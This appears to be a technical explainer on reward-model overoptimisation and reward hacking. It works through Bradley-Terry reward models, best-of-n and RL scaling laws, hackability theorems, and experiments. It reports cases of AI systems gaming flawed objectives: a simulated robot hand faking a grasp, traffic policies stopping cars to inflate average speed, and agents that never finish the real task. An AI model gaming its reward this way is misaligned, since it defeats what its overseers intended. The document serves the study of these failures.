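Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). A comparison ranked correctly with a score gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one ranked incorrectly with the same gap adds 2.13. One mistake at this gap therefore adds as much to the loss as about 17 correct rankings.

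Suppose 100 people compare each pair of three answers. Seventy-three prefer A to B, and 73 prefer B to C. Each of these results corresponds to a score gap of 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, and the model predicts that 88 people will prefer A to C. If only 60 do, no set of scores can match all three results. Maximum likelihood estimation then gives two gaps of about 0.46, which predict 61, 61 and 72. These predictions match A's total of 133 wins but not the result for any pair. If equal majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, all three answers would receive the same score.

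For a language model, Liu and colleagues explain, designers usually take a pretrained model, remove its final layer and add one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, the rest of the network supplies a list of features φ for each prompt and answer (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and training finds a weight for each. The score gap is then

r(A) − r(B) = η · [φ(A) − φ(B)]

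where η is the list of weights. This is ordinary logistic regression on differences between features. In practice training usually adjusts the whole network, so the features change as well.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Zhao proves that adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, because the constant cancels:

[r(A) + c] − [r(B) + c] = r(A) − r(B)

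Scores of 0.62 and 0.48 thus mean the same as 100.62 and 100.48. The constant does not change which output scores highest, but because it is arbitrary, the score has no meaningful zero. The comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is acceptable. A designer also cannot treat a higher score on one prompt than on another as evidence of a better answer.

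The feature version of the formula shows a larger gap. If both answers in every pair are polite, their politeness features are the same, so the difference is zero and the comparisons contain no information about the weight on politeness. The finished function will still score a rude answer, and that score will depend on the network's starting weights and chance details of its training.

The same is true of any output unlike the ones people compared. People have compared only a tiny share of possible outputs, so a reward model's scores for the rest are extrapolations.

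### A score that is 92 per cent accurate and ranks the worst output first

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example in which a prompt has three possible outputs. The learned score is 60 per cent true value and 40 per cent a spurious feature, which the preference data reward although it does not make an output better.

| Output | Reference probability | True value | Spurious feature | Learned score |
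|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64 |

To find the accuracy, draw two outputs from the reference policy and ignore draws in which they are the same. The pair is the first and second outputs with probability 2 × 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.4802, and the learned score orders them correctly. Each pair that includes the third output has probability 2 × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0196, and the score gets both wrong. The accuracy is

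0.4802 / (0.4802 + 0.0196 + 0.0196) = 0.925

Now let best-of-n select by the learned score. It returns the third output whenever at least one draw produces it, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It returns the second output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise it returns the first. The mean true value is therefore

0.9 × (0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ) + 0.6 × 0.49ⁿ + 0.4 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

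With one draw, the mean is 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.743. With four draws, it is 0.9 × 0.865 + 0.6 × 0.058 + 0.4 × 0.078, or about 0.84. With 100 draws, the second output has almost no chance of being selected, and the mean is 0.9 × 0.133 + 0.4 × 0.867, or about 0.47.

| Number of draws | Chance of returning the third output | Mean learned score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
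| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Four draws give the best result, and with 19 or more, selection does worse than taking a single output at random. With a few draws, selection mostly replaces the second output with the first, and the learned score ranks that pair correctly. With many draws, the first output is almost always available, so the only remaining choice is between the first and the third, which the score ranks incorrectly.

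The scores of those two outputs differ by only 0.02, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose the third output over the first 50.5 per cent of the time. A maximiser takes the third output whenever it can, however small the margin. Gans optimises with a KL penalty instead of best-of-n and reaches the same result, because the policy puts nearly all its probability on the third output as the penalty shrinks.

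In a system that acts over many steps, an error in the learned reward at a single state can ruin the policy that maximizes it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the learned reward is correct everywhere except at an instrumental goal, a state that is useful for reaching the real goal. The real goal gives a large reward, M, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state afterwards. The learned reward gives M/20 for each step at the instrumental goal. If M is 100 and each visit to the real goal takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the real goal yields about 0.1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields 5. The best policy under the learned reward therefore never finishes the task. The environment was designed to produce this result, so the example shows that a small error can be ruinous, but not how often small errors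 are.

### Why independent noise cannot explain a fall

One kind of error leads to disappointment without making the result worse. Suppose the learned score of an output is its true value plus an error independent of that value, U = V + Z. Let V be normally distributed across outputs with mean μ and variance σ_V², and let Z be normal with mean zero and variance σ_Z². A designer who selects an output with a score of u wants to know its expected true value, E[V | U = u].

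To find it, look for a number k that makes V − kU uncorrelated with U:

Cov(V − kU, U) = σ_V² − k(σ_V² + σ_Z²) = 0

k = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_Z²)

Since V and U are jointly normal, V − kU is then also independent of U. Learning the score does not change its expected value, which is μ − kμ. Adding ku back gives

E[V | U = u] = μ + k(u − μ)

If true value and error have equal variance, k is one half. An output that scores 3 points above average is then expected to be worth only 1.5 points above average. Selection favours outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, which makes the winner look better than it is.

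But k is positive, so a higher score still means a higher expected value. With both variances equal to 1, best-of-100 raises the learned score by about 3.5 and true value by about 1.8, while best-of-10,000 raises them by about 5.4 and 2.7. More selection widens the gap between the two gains, but it always raises expected true value.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this formula and an approximate version for small bounded errors. In their experiments, they saw true value fall, as measured by a larger reward model used in place of people, and concluded that something other than this kind of noise must be involved. Independent errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution can behave differently. In Gans's example, the errors are not independent of the output's value. The learned score is too low by 0.28 and 0.12 for the two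 common outputs and too high by 0.24 for the rare, bad one.

### Errors that grow in unusual outputs

Gao and colleagues think the falls they saw came mainly from outputs outside the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better among the answers that people compared, so the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. They report that optimised policies in related experiments did write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

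A simple example shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose an answer of x hundred words has a true value of x − x²/10, so that detail helps up to 500 words and hurts after that. People compare only answers between 100 and 300 words long. A straight line with a slope of about 0.6 fits these comparisons well and orders every pair in that range correctly.

| Length in words | True value | Learned score |
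|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 2,000 | −20 | 12.0 |

This score has 100 per cent accuracy on answers like those in its data, but it is highest for the longest answer the system can write. More comparisons of answers between 100 and 300 words might allow a model to fit the slight curve, if it can represent one. Extrapolating from that fit would still depend on the curve continuing in the same way outside that range.

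Gao and colleagues give a real example of selecting answers with a weak reward model. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring answer was "A sponge" among 10 samples, a remark about stirring liquids among 30, and a description of a tornado among 100. From the first of these answers to the last, the reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the larger model's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

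With 30,000 draws, the winner was a statement about potholes, which the larger model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The search was now wide enough to find a wrong answer that even the stand-in for true value scored above the right one. This is one prompt, and Gao and colleagues warn that individual questions follow the trend less cleanly than averages do.

### Valued features that the objective omits

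True utility can also fall when the score is accurate about everything it measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which people value. The objective counts only some of these attributes, but all of them compete for limited resources.

Their example is a content recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers optimise those two.

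Suppose the platform starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being. The squares of these four amounts add up to 100.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement, which is a good trade. Later the trade gets worse, but the system continues because its objective has no term for diversity or well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

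Omitting an attribute isn't always a disaster, since its minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem gives the condition for a severe loss, which is roughly that no attribute can go to an extreme while total value stays above a fixed level. We would expect this if each extra unit of a good adds less value and takes more resources than the last. Then, for any chosen level of true value, full optimisation ends below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

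This depends largely on competition for resources. If the system could raise revenue without using anything that well-being needs, it would have no reason to reduce well-being. The model also assumes that the system keeps optimising until it reaches the maximum.

Learning from comparisons does not remove this problem, because a learned score omits any feature that the comparisons never varied, such as politeness in the earlier example. A designer who writes an objective by hand has a list of what it contains, but a reward model provides no such list, so people may not notice that a feature is missing until the system has sacrificed it for a higher score.

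### When a proxy is safe however hard one optimises it

A designer might still hope for an imperfect objective, or proxy, that is safe under any amount of optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy U hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

E[U | π′] > E[U | π] and E[V | π′] < E[V | π]

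With an unhackable proxy, no change that raises the expected score can lower expected true value.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot never chooses at random whether to clean a room.

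The second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time has a proxy value of 0.5 but a true value of 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse option higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is generally the case in environments with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as true value does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value.

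The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a sum over states and actions, in which each reward is multiplied by how often the policy collects it. Expected reward is therefore linear in these frequencies, and one can picture U and V as arrows in the space of frequencies, leaving out any part of the rewards that no policy can affect. If the arrows differ in direction by an angle θ, take a small step along

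d = U/|U| − V/|V|

Then U · d = |U|(1 − cos θ), which is positive, and V · d = −|V|(1 − cos θ), which is negative, so the step raises the proxy and lowers true value. The set of all random policies has room for a small step in any direction, so the proxy is safe only if the two arrows point the same way.

Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only almost deterministic ones, does not help, because both sets still leave this room. For a finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from V and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition to the original statement, that the frequencies for the listed policies must not all lie on one line. It also rederives the main theorem as a special case of a result that covers errors in a system's model of the world. The guarantee for finite lists has limited practical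 use, because the proof constructs the unhackable proxy from the true reward, which the designer does not have.

Skalse and colleagues infer that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim of hackability, since a learned reward will almost never rank all policies exactly as V does, but it does not show that optimizing such a reward is unsafe. A proxy counts as hackable if it misorders one pair of policies by a trivial amount, even if no training run would ever move from one to the other. It also counts if it undervalues something wonderful that the system was never going to do, such as their example of a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes.

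They acknowledge these limits, writing that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, Gans's score is hackable, yet best-of-4 still raises mean true value from 0.74 to 0.84. The theorem rules out a proxy that can be safely optimised without limit, but it does not show where to stop.

### Whether a large model and enough data would be sufficient

Someone who trains reward models could reply that these are all toy examples. A large network trained on many comparisons has learned a lot about what people like, and might judge even unusual outputs well enough.

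Gao and colleagues trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Larger models and models trained on more data gave better results after optimisation, and the part of the decline that they attribute to unusual outputs shrank smoothly as the models grew. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation about equally well, whatever their size. Accuracy therefore carries some information about what happens near the maximum. These were GPT-3-era models, and today's reward models may well do better.

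Higher accuracy gives limited protection when bad outputs are rare. If the third output in Gans's example is ten times rarer, with a probability of 0.002, and the other two are equally likely, the learned score's accuracy rises from 92.5 to 99.2 per cent. But best-of-1,000 now returns the bad output 86 per cent of the time, and mean true value is again 0.47. The same damage still occurs, but after about ten times as many draws.

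More generally, if outputs whose scores are far too high have total probability p under the reference policy, best-of-n returns one of them with probability at most np. To keep that below 1 per cent for 100 draws, p must be below 1 in 10,000. To be 95 per cent confident that it is, a designer would have to check about 30,000 outputs from the reference policy and find none with such a score. This is feasible for some products, but the bound applies only to best-of-n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and can turn a very rare output into the usual one.

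Some errors also do not shrink with more data. More comparisons between polite answers still give no information about rudeness. If labellers consistently prefer answers that look right to answers that are right, more labels teach the model that preference more exactly. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not. Their own experiments exclude this kind of error because they treat the larger reward model's scores as correct by definition.

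The reply is most plausible for narrow tasks and modest optimisation, where the policy's outputs remain much like those that people compared. Beyond that, it depends on what Zhao calls the reward-model generalisation gap, the difference between how well the score predicts preferences on the outputs that supplied the training data and how well it does so on the optimised policy's outputs. Ordinary held-out accuracy does not measure this gap. A designer can estimate it only by optimising the policy first and then asking people to compare its outputs.

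## How far a learned objective can be optimised before results get worse

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an experiment on how optimising a learned score affects quality as judged by people. The researchers fitted a reward model to human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then trained policies against it that ranged from close to the reference policy to far from it. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. They judged that light optimisation improved the summaries and further optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually, the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

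That experiment shows that results improve and then get worse as optimisation increases, but a designer also needs to know where the peak is and what shifts it. Finding out takes many comparisons at each of many optimisation strengths, and human labels are expensive.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores they treated as true value in the experiment. The design has four steps.

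1. The reference policy writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scores both answers in each pair, and the researchers record the higher-scoring one as preferred.
3. They fit a smaller reward model to these comparisons, without giving it the gold scores.
4. They optimise a policy against the smaller model and score the results with both models.

The last step needs only computing time, so the researchers can measure the gap between the learned score and "true value" at as many points as they like.

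Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, twice as many as the largest learned model. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10 per cent for testing. They optimised with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They shifted the scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

### The two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and R the mean gold score. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that

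R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning that

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is how fast optimisation improves results at first, and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted, rather than deriving them from theory. They doubt that the second formula holds near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

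Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve:

| Method | Value of d at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |

### A worked example

Take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, so that R(d) = d(1 − 0.2d). These are made-up values. The peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, and the gain there is 1.25. To turn this into a number of draws, Gao and colleagues use the formula

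KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives n of about 1,400. Suppose also that the learned score rises by 1 for each unit of d. (In the experiments it rose in roughly this way, though a straight line did not fit well.)

| Draws | KL divergence | Learned score (equal to d) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
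| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Between 1,400 and a million draws, the learned score rises by another 1.08 while true value falls by 0.23. Someone who watched only the learned score would think the system was still improving.

The curve is also quite flat near its peak, so a designer who is unsure where the peak lies can stop well short of it and lose little. With 100 draws, the designer gets 94 per cent of the best possible gain with a fourteenth of the computation.

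Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for converting draws to KL divergence gives an upper bound, and that the actual divergence can be much smaller. If a policy has only two possible answers, each equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however many draws one takes. The formula is accurate when the policy is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, which is plausible for long answers but false for one-word ones. Gao and colleagues used this formula to compute d from n, so their curve is still right as a function of n, but the figure of 6.25 may overstate how far the policy has moved.

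KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning peaked and then declined at far higher KL divergence than best-of-n, so a KL limit that suits best-of-n cannot be copied unchanged to a reinforcement learning run. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against learned scores instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak.

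### Larger reward models and more data

With larger reward models, β fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size. (The size of the policy made little difference to where the peak fell, though they tried only two sizes.)

In the worked example, halving β to 0.1 doubles the best gain to 2.5 and moves the peak to d = 5. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion draws to reach that peak, so a designer using it would never see results decline, but one using reinforcement learning still might.

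The effect of data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, larger models generally improved faster with more data. Repeating the same data barely helped. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

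Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. The summarisation study offers a hint. Its reward models gained about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy with each doubling of the data from 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. If that logarithmic trend continued, 500 times more data, or about nine doublings, would add about 10 points.

### Whether there is only one peak

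It would help a designer to know whether results that start getting worse will keep getting worse. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer a theorem that, as n grows, the expected true value under best-of-n changes direction at most once. It could rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

They claim that, for any bounded true reward, mean true value changes direction at most once as the number of draws grows. This is too strong. In one counterexample, outputs are ranked by learned score, and true value is 0 below the top 10 per cent, 1 from there to the top 0.1 per cent, 0 from there to the top 0.001 per cent, and 1 above that. If the highest-scoring draw is chosen, its mean true value is about 0.10 for one draw, 0.91 for 100, 0.10 for 10,000 and 1.00 for a million, so it changes direction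 twice. The claim holds if true value itself changes direction at most once up the ranking. That may be a fair description of an average over many prompts, but it fails for some single prompts. In the riddle about what is full of holes, the gold score of the chosen answer rose, fell and rose again.

Some tasks can also get worse without the average showing it. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the robot's policy proposed several short sequences of actions, a simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers put errors into the simulator used for scoring and kept an accurate copy for checking, so they did not need a gold model.

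Across 60 tasks and three kinds of error, going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent. With an accurate simulator, it reached 49.8 per cent. But in one group of tasks involving people, going from 30 to 75 candidates lowered safe completion from 82 to 70 per cent and raised safety violations from 10 to 18 per cent. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed a strong effect, and the result rests on 50 episodes at each setting. Still, a designer who looked only at the average could choose 75 candidates and make those tasks more dangerous.

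### How the attainable gain depends on data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the rule for data that Gao and colleagues could not find. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the largest KL divergence that the designer allows, and Δ the gain in mean true value over the reference policy. The best attainable gain grows roughly as

Δ ∝ √min(log M, K)

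When K is smaller than log M, the policy cannot move far enough to use everything in the data. If log M is smaller, the policy has room to move further, but the data contain no information about where it should move.

The proof uses a simple model. There are many possible responses, and each has a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. The reference policy chooses among these without knowing their values, and the designer has M comparisons between pairs chosen in advance. Whatever method the designer uses to fit a score,

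Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K comes from a standard inequality. For any two probability distributions P and Q and any function f,

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + ln E_Q[exp(f)]

Let P describe the optimised policy's choices and Q the reference policy's, and let f = t(V − μ) for some positive number t. Under Q the chosen response's value is normal, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

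Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The same square root appears in the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted.

The part with M comes from counting the responses compared, which number at most 2M for M comparisons. Because the values are independent, the labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those has an expected gain of zero. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best compared response relevant to the prompt. On average, about 2pM compared responses are relevant, and the expected maximum of N normal values is at most σ√(2 ln N) above their mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average response.

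Aouad and colleagues also show that a designer can come close to this limit by comparing every pair among √(2M) responses. This takes about M comparisons and gives a complete ranking if the labels contain no mistakes. The gain then has the same form, with ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(1 + 2pM). The first logarithm is about half the second when M is large, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about √2. The result keeps the same form when the labels contain random mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

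The model leaves out an important purpose of reward models, which is to score answers nobody has compared. In the model, a comparison gives no information about other answers. The fraction p is a rough stand-in for generalisation between prompts. The model also contains no overoptimisation if the designer uses the best possible score, which is the expected true value given the data. With that score, increasing K eventually stops helping but never makes results worse. Results get worse only if the reward model's errors are worse than the data make necessary, as they are in real reward models.

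### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested whether real reward models follow the law, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and learned models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts on coding, mathematics, writing and other topics, and made 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They tested each learned model on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 draws, and recorded the highest mean gold score reached at any number of draws.

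They fitted four possible growth rules, each of the form a + b · f(M), to ten models trained on different amounts of data. The table gives the share of the variation (R²) that each rule explains for the 0.6-billion-parameter models under best-of-n.

| f(M) | Labels without mistakes | Labels with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
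| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

Across all model sizes and both ways of optimising, the square-root-log rule had an R² of 0.970 to 0.992 without label mistakes and 0.947 to 0.963 when about a third of the labels were wrong.

These results make it very unlikely that gains grow in proportion to the data or its square root. They are much weaker evidence for √log M over log M, because the two curves look almost the same over this range. Tests favoured √log M for the two larger models with clean labels, but the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest models, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels.

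Increasing M also meant adding prompts, so the experiment does not show what happens when people make more comparisons on the prompts they already have. Each update of the network used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Some of the improvement might therefore come from longer training, although the repeated passes in the 2022 experiments suggest that this matters less than fresh data.

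### What the law implies for a budget

Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons is a 500-fold increase. It raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, and the square root from 2.53 to 3.55, or by about 40 per cent. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would raise it by only 22 per cent. (The measured gain need not change by the same percentages, because the fitted rule includes the constant a.)

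In practice, the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Suppose a designer with 10,000 comparisons finds that results peak at a KL divergence of 4. With 100,000 comparisons, the budget can rise by at most ln 10, or about 2.3, to 6.3. A more cautious rule, based on what Aouad and colleagues show is attainable, allows half that increase, to about 5.2.

For best-of-n, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so a small increase in the permitted divergence allows many more draws. A divergence of 4 corresponds to about 150 draws and one of 6.3 to about 1,500, so ten times the data permits up to ten times the draws, or about three times as many under the cautious version.

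A designer can use the rule to adjust a budget, but not to choose the initial one. The right initial budget depends on p and on the quality of the reward model, so the designer still has to find the peak at one data size by checking outputs against a better standard than the learned score. The published fits also concern the height of the peak, so they don't test whether its position moves as the rule predicts.

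### From gold models to people and trained policies

Aouad and colleagues tested two ways of optimising, best-of-n and a method that gives more weight to the higher-scoring of the 8,192 sampled responses, which imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Both methods can return only responses that the reference policy has already produced, whereas training can make very rare responses common. They list policy training and human preferences as future work.

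Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies for creative writing. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one. The policy learned by DPO from judgements of its own new stories. The gold model had 32 billion parameters. The paper reports quality as Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons.

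In one run, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that had been fitted to preferences and reasoned before answering reached a peak rating of 803, then fell to 501. A policy trained for the same time with an off-the-shelf version of that judge, which had never seen the preference data, was rated 542. Fitting the judge to preferences therefore produced a better policy at the peak but a worse one by the end. Larger judges usually helped. Among judges that answered without reasoning, moving from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's best ratings by about 160 points, enough to win 72 per cent of comparisons. Raychev and colleagues did not vary the number of comparisons used to fit the judges, so their results do not test the data law for trained policies.

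Their experiment also shows how far a gold model's judgements can differ from a human reader's. The gold model was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with them 79 per cent of the time on human-written stories. Nobody checked whether it agreed with people about stories from heavily optimised policies, and a gold model can make mistakes on unusual outputs. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, one from each kind of judge, and preferred the kind that the gold model favoured only 42 times. In one of the runs that the gold model rated highly, 94 per cent of the stories at the peak began with the same line. The gold model compared only two stories at a time, so it could not penalise this repetition.

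## What changes when the system becomes more capable

An overoptimisation curve describes one system under increasing optimisation pressure. Designers also replace their systems with more capable ones, which can find, understand or carry out options that the old ones could not. Even if an objective worked well over the old options, the new option that maximises it may be much worse.

### The argument from a larger set of options

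Arbital's *Context disaster* makes this argument under the heading "More possibilities, more problems". Let L be the set of policies a system can find during development, and M the larger set it can find after a capability gain, which includes all of L. During development the system carries out π₁, the policy in L with the highest E[U | π], and people observe that it is good by V. After the gain, if M contains a policy π₀ with a higher E[U | π], a system that maximises U switches to it. Enlarging the set cannot lower the maximum of U, but it can raise or lower V at that maximum.

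Arbital points out that this has the same form as an unforeseen maximum, except that the options the system had in development take the place of those the designer thought of. This designer has watched a real system behave well, whereas someone who proposes to maximise smiles relies on imagination. The designer's observations are correct but give no information about π₀, because the system could not have chosen it during development.

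The earlier example of a score fitted to answer length shows how this can happen without anyone changing the objective. A system that can write at most 500 words writes 500, which is the ideal length and has a true value of 2.5. If a new version can write 2,000 words, it writes 2,000, and the true value falls to −20.

More testing during development does not guarantee how the system will behave once it is more capable. The Alignment Forum version of *Context disaster* compares these two stages to two barrels. Draws from the first barrel give no statistical guarantee about the second, though they can be informative if the barrels are similar.

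So the argument establishes that a good record can be followed by a bad outcome, but not how often this will happen. Some of the new options will score higher than π₁ on both U and V.

Learned objectives are vulnerable to this problem because their data usually come from the earlier system. The comparisons used to fit the score and the held-out comparisons used to check it therefore both concern L, and the score is an extrapolation over the rest of M. A learned decision rule has a similar weakness, since its training examples come from earlier situations.

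### Larger policies under nine flawed objectives

The first systematic experiments used hand-written objectives. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed objectives in four simulations, trained policies on them by reinforcement learning, and scored the policies by a separate "true" reward. Their main measure of capability was the size of the policy's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

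| Simulation | Flaw in the objective | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 response | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
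| COVID-19 response | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the third case, a policy controls some of the cars joining a motorway. Small networks learned to let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Large ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road. This scores well because it can raise the average speed, even when it makes the average journey longer. In a made-up example, if ten cars all travel at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20 and the average journey over a kilometre takes 50 seconds. If one car stops and the other nine speed up to 25, the average speed rises to 22.5. But if the stopped car waits ten minutes before it can go, the average journey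 takes 100 seconds.

Below a certain size, the networks showed no sign of this strategy. Pan and colleagues call such shifts phase transitions, and conclude that a designer who extrapolates from smaller models can miss them. In most of the nine cases, the flawed objective had a strong positive correlation with true reward across a policy's runs, so a designer could have been reassured by checking the correlation and still have trained a policy that did worse.

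Two of the five falls depend on what the researchers chose to count as true reward. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger policy imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored badly only because the true reward included the political damage from acting before people could see an emergency. For insulin dosing, larger policies reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin, and the true reward measured the expected cost to a patient who could not easily afford it. In both cases, the system ignored something its objective left out, but these cases are milder than the motorway case, in which the policy defeated the purpose of the objective.

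Whether an objective looks safe can depend on which kind of capability increases, so the four harmless cases also need a qualification. In Riverraid, giving too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as the network grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained a policy for longer on an objective with this flaw, true reward rose and then fell. In the traffic simulation, finer control over a car's acceleration also lowered true reward, while the objective's score stayed about the same.

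Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad policies without measuring true reward. Their detectors measure how much a new policy's action probabilities differ from those of a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, in the same situations. The researchers rated each detector by how often it gives a random problematic policy a higher anomaly score than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

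| Task | Average difference (Hellinger distance) | Range of differences (Hellinger distance) |
|---|---|---|
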